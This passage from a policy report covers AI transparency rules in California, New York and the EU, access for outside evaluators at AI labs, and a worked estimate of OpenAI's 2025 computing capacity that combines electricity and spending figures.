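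Governments have started to require some disclosure, but much of it goes only to officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, whenever they release a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

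They must also report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. About every three months, they must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Outsiders can't get these confidential reports through the state's public-records law, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents.

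SB 53 covers internal deployment. A company that uses a powerful model for months and never releases it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't have to publish a release report, but it should tell the state about any catastrophic risks it has assessed. Officials would then learn about those risks, but not necessarily about the training method or the pace of progress.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

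The European Union's AI Act requires more detail about how companies build their models. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents covering the model's design, training process, data sources and computing used. Regulators can ask to see these, and businesses that build on the model get a separate, less detailed set. The public gets a summary of the training data. Developers that release their models under a free licence are exempt from some of these duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

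The Act is weaker on internal deployment, because its main duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market. Its preamble says these duties shouldn't apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, usually 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission may learn of some large models before the public does.

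Confidential reports help officials respond to a danger, and companies may be more candid in reports that rivals can't read. But these reports do little for forecasters, or for doctors choosing a model. For example, an official could know that a company's internal model is far ahead of its public one while every published forecast is still based on the public one.

Whistleblower protections fill a small part of this gap. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law to the authorities, but it doesn't permit an engineer to publish a better way of filtering data.

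### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see unreleased models, failed experiments and internal test scores, which no other source in the table reliably shows.

The most informative result so far seems to be METR's investigation at Anthropic. It began in August, a month before Amodei's promise, so it is better evidence of what this kind of access can achieve than of whether the companies have kept their word. The public received a heavily redacted report. How much readers gain from the new arrangement will depend on who controls publication, which was still in dispute in early October.

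As a compromise, companies could let evaluators publish measurements without methods. Forecasters would learn a lot from a statement that internal scores rose by 12 points in six months, while rivals would learn little. An explanation of how the company raised the scores would help both.

Evaluators can miss unpublished work too. They can examine only what the company gives them access to, and if they visit for a few months, they can miss a project that starts soon after they leave. An evaluator at Anthropic also learns nothing about an industrial firm that trains its own inspection system.

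### Combining two estimates of OpenAI's computing

Two rough sources can give a better estimate together than either does alone, as long as they don't share errors. For example, we can estimate OpenAI's average computing in 2025 from both electricity and money.

The electricity figures suggest that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the year and 1,743,000 at the end. If the number grew at a steady percentage rate, the average was about 900,000. With the same proportional uncertainty as Epoch AI's year-end estimate, the range is about 650,000 to 1.13 million.

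For the second estimate, Epoch AI says that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That puts the 2025 budget at about $16.7 billion. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

average H100-equivalents = $16.7 billion ÷ (8,760 × price per hour)

At $1.50 to $3 an hour, the range Denain and Wu used for most training, the answer is about 630,000 to 1.27 million.

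The two ranges overlap almost completely, which is reassuring. If both are 90% ranges with independent errors, we can also combine them. Because the errors are proportional, we measure each range's half-width, w, on a logarithmic scale:

combined w = 1 ÷ √(1/w₁² + 1/w₂²)

The half-widths are about 0.28 for the electricity estimate and 0.35 for the money estimate, which combine to give 0.22. The combined range is about 700,000 to 1.08 million. Its upper end is 1.5 times its lower end, compared with 1.7 times for electricity alone and 2.0 times for money alone.

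The improvement is modest, and it depends on the errors being independent. The power figures came from OpenAI, and the spending figures probably did too, so OpenAI could have inflated both if it wanted to look bigger. Satellite images of the data centres would be a better check on either figure.

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. If the split was exactly even, its R&D used the equivalent of about 350,000 to 540,000 H100s on average. That total includes both published and unpublished research.
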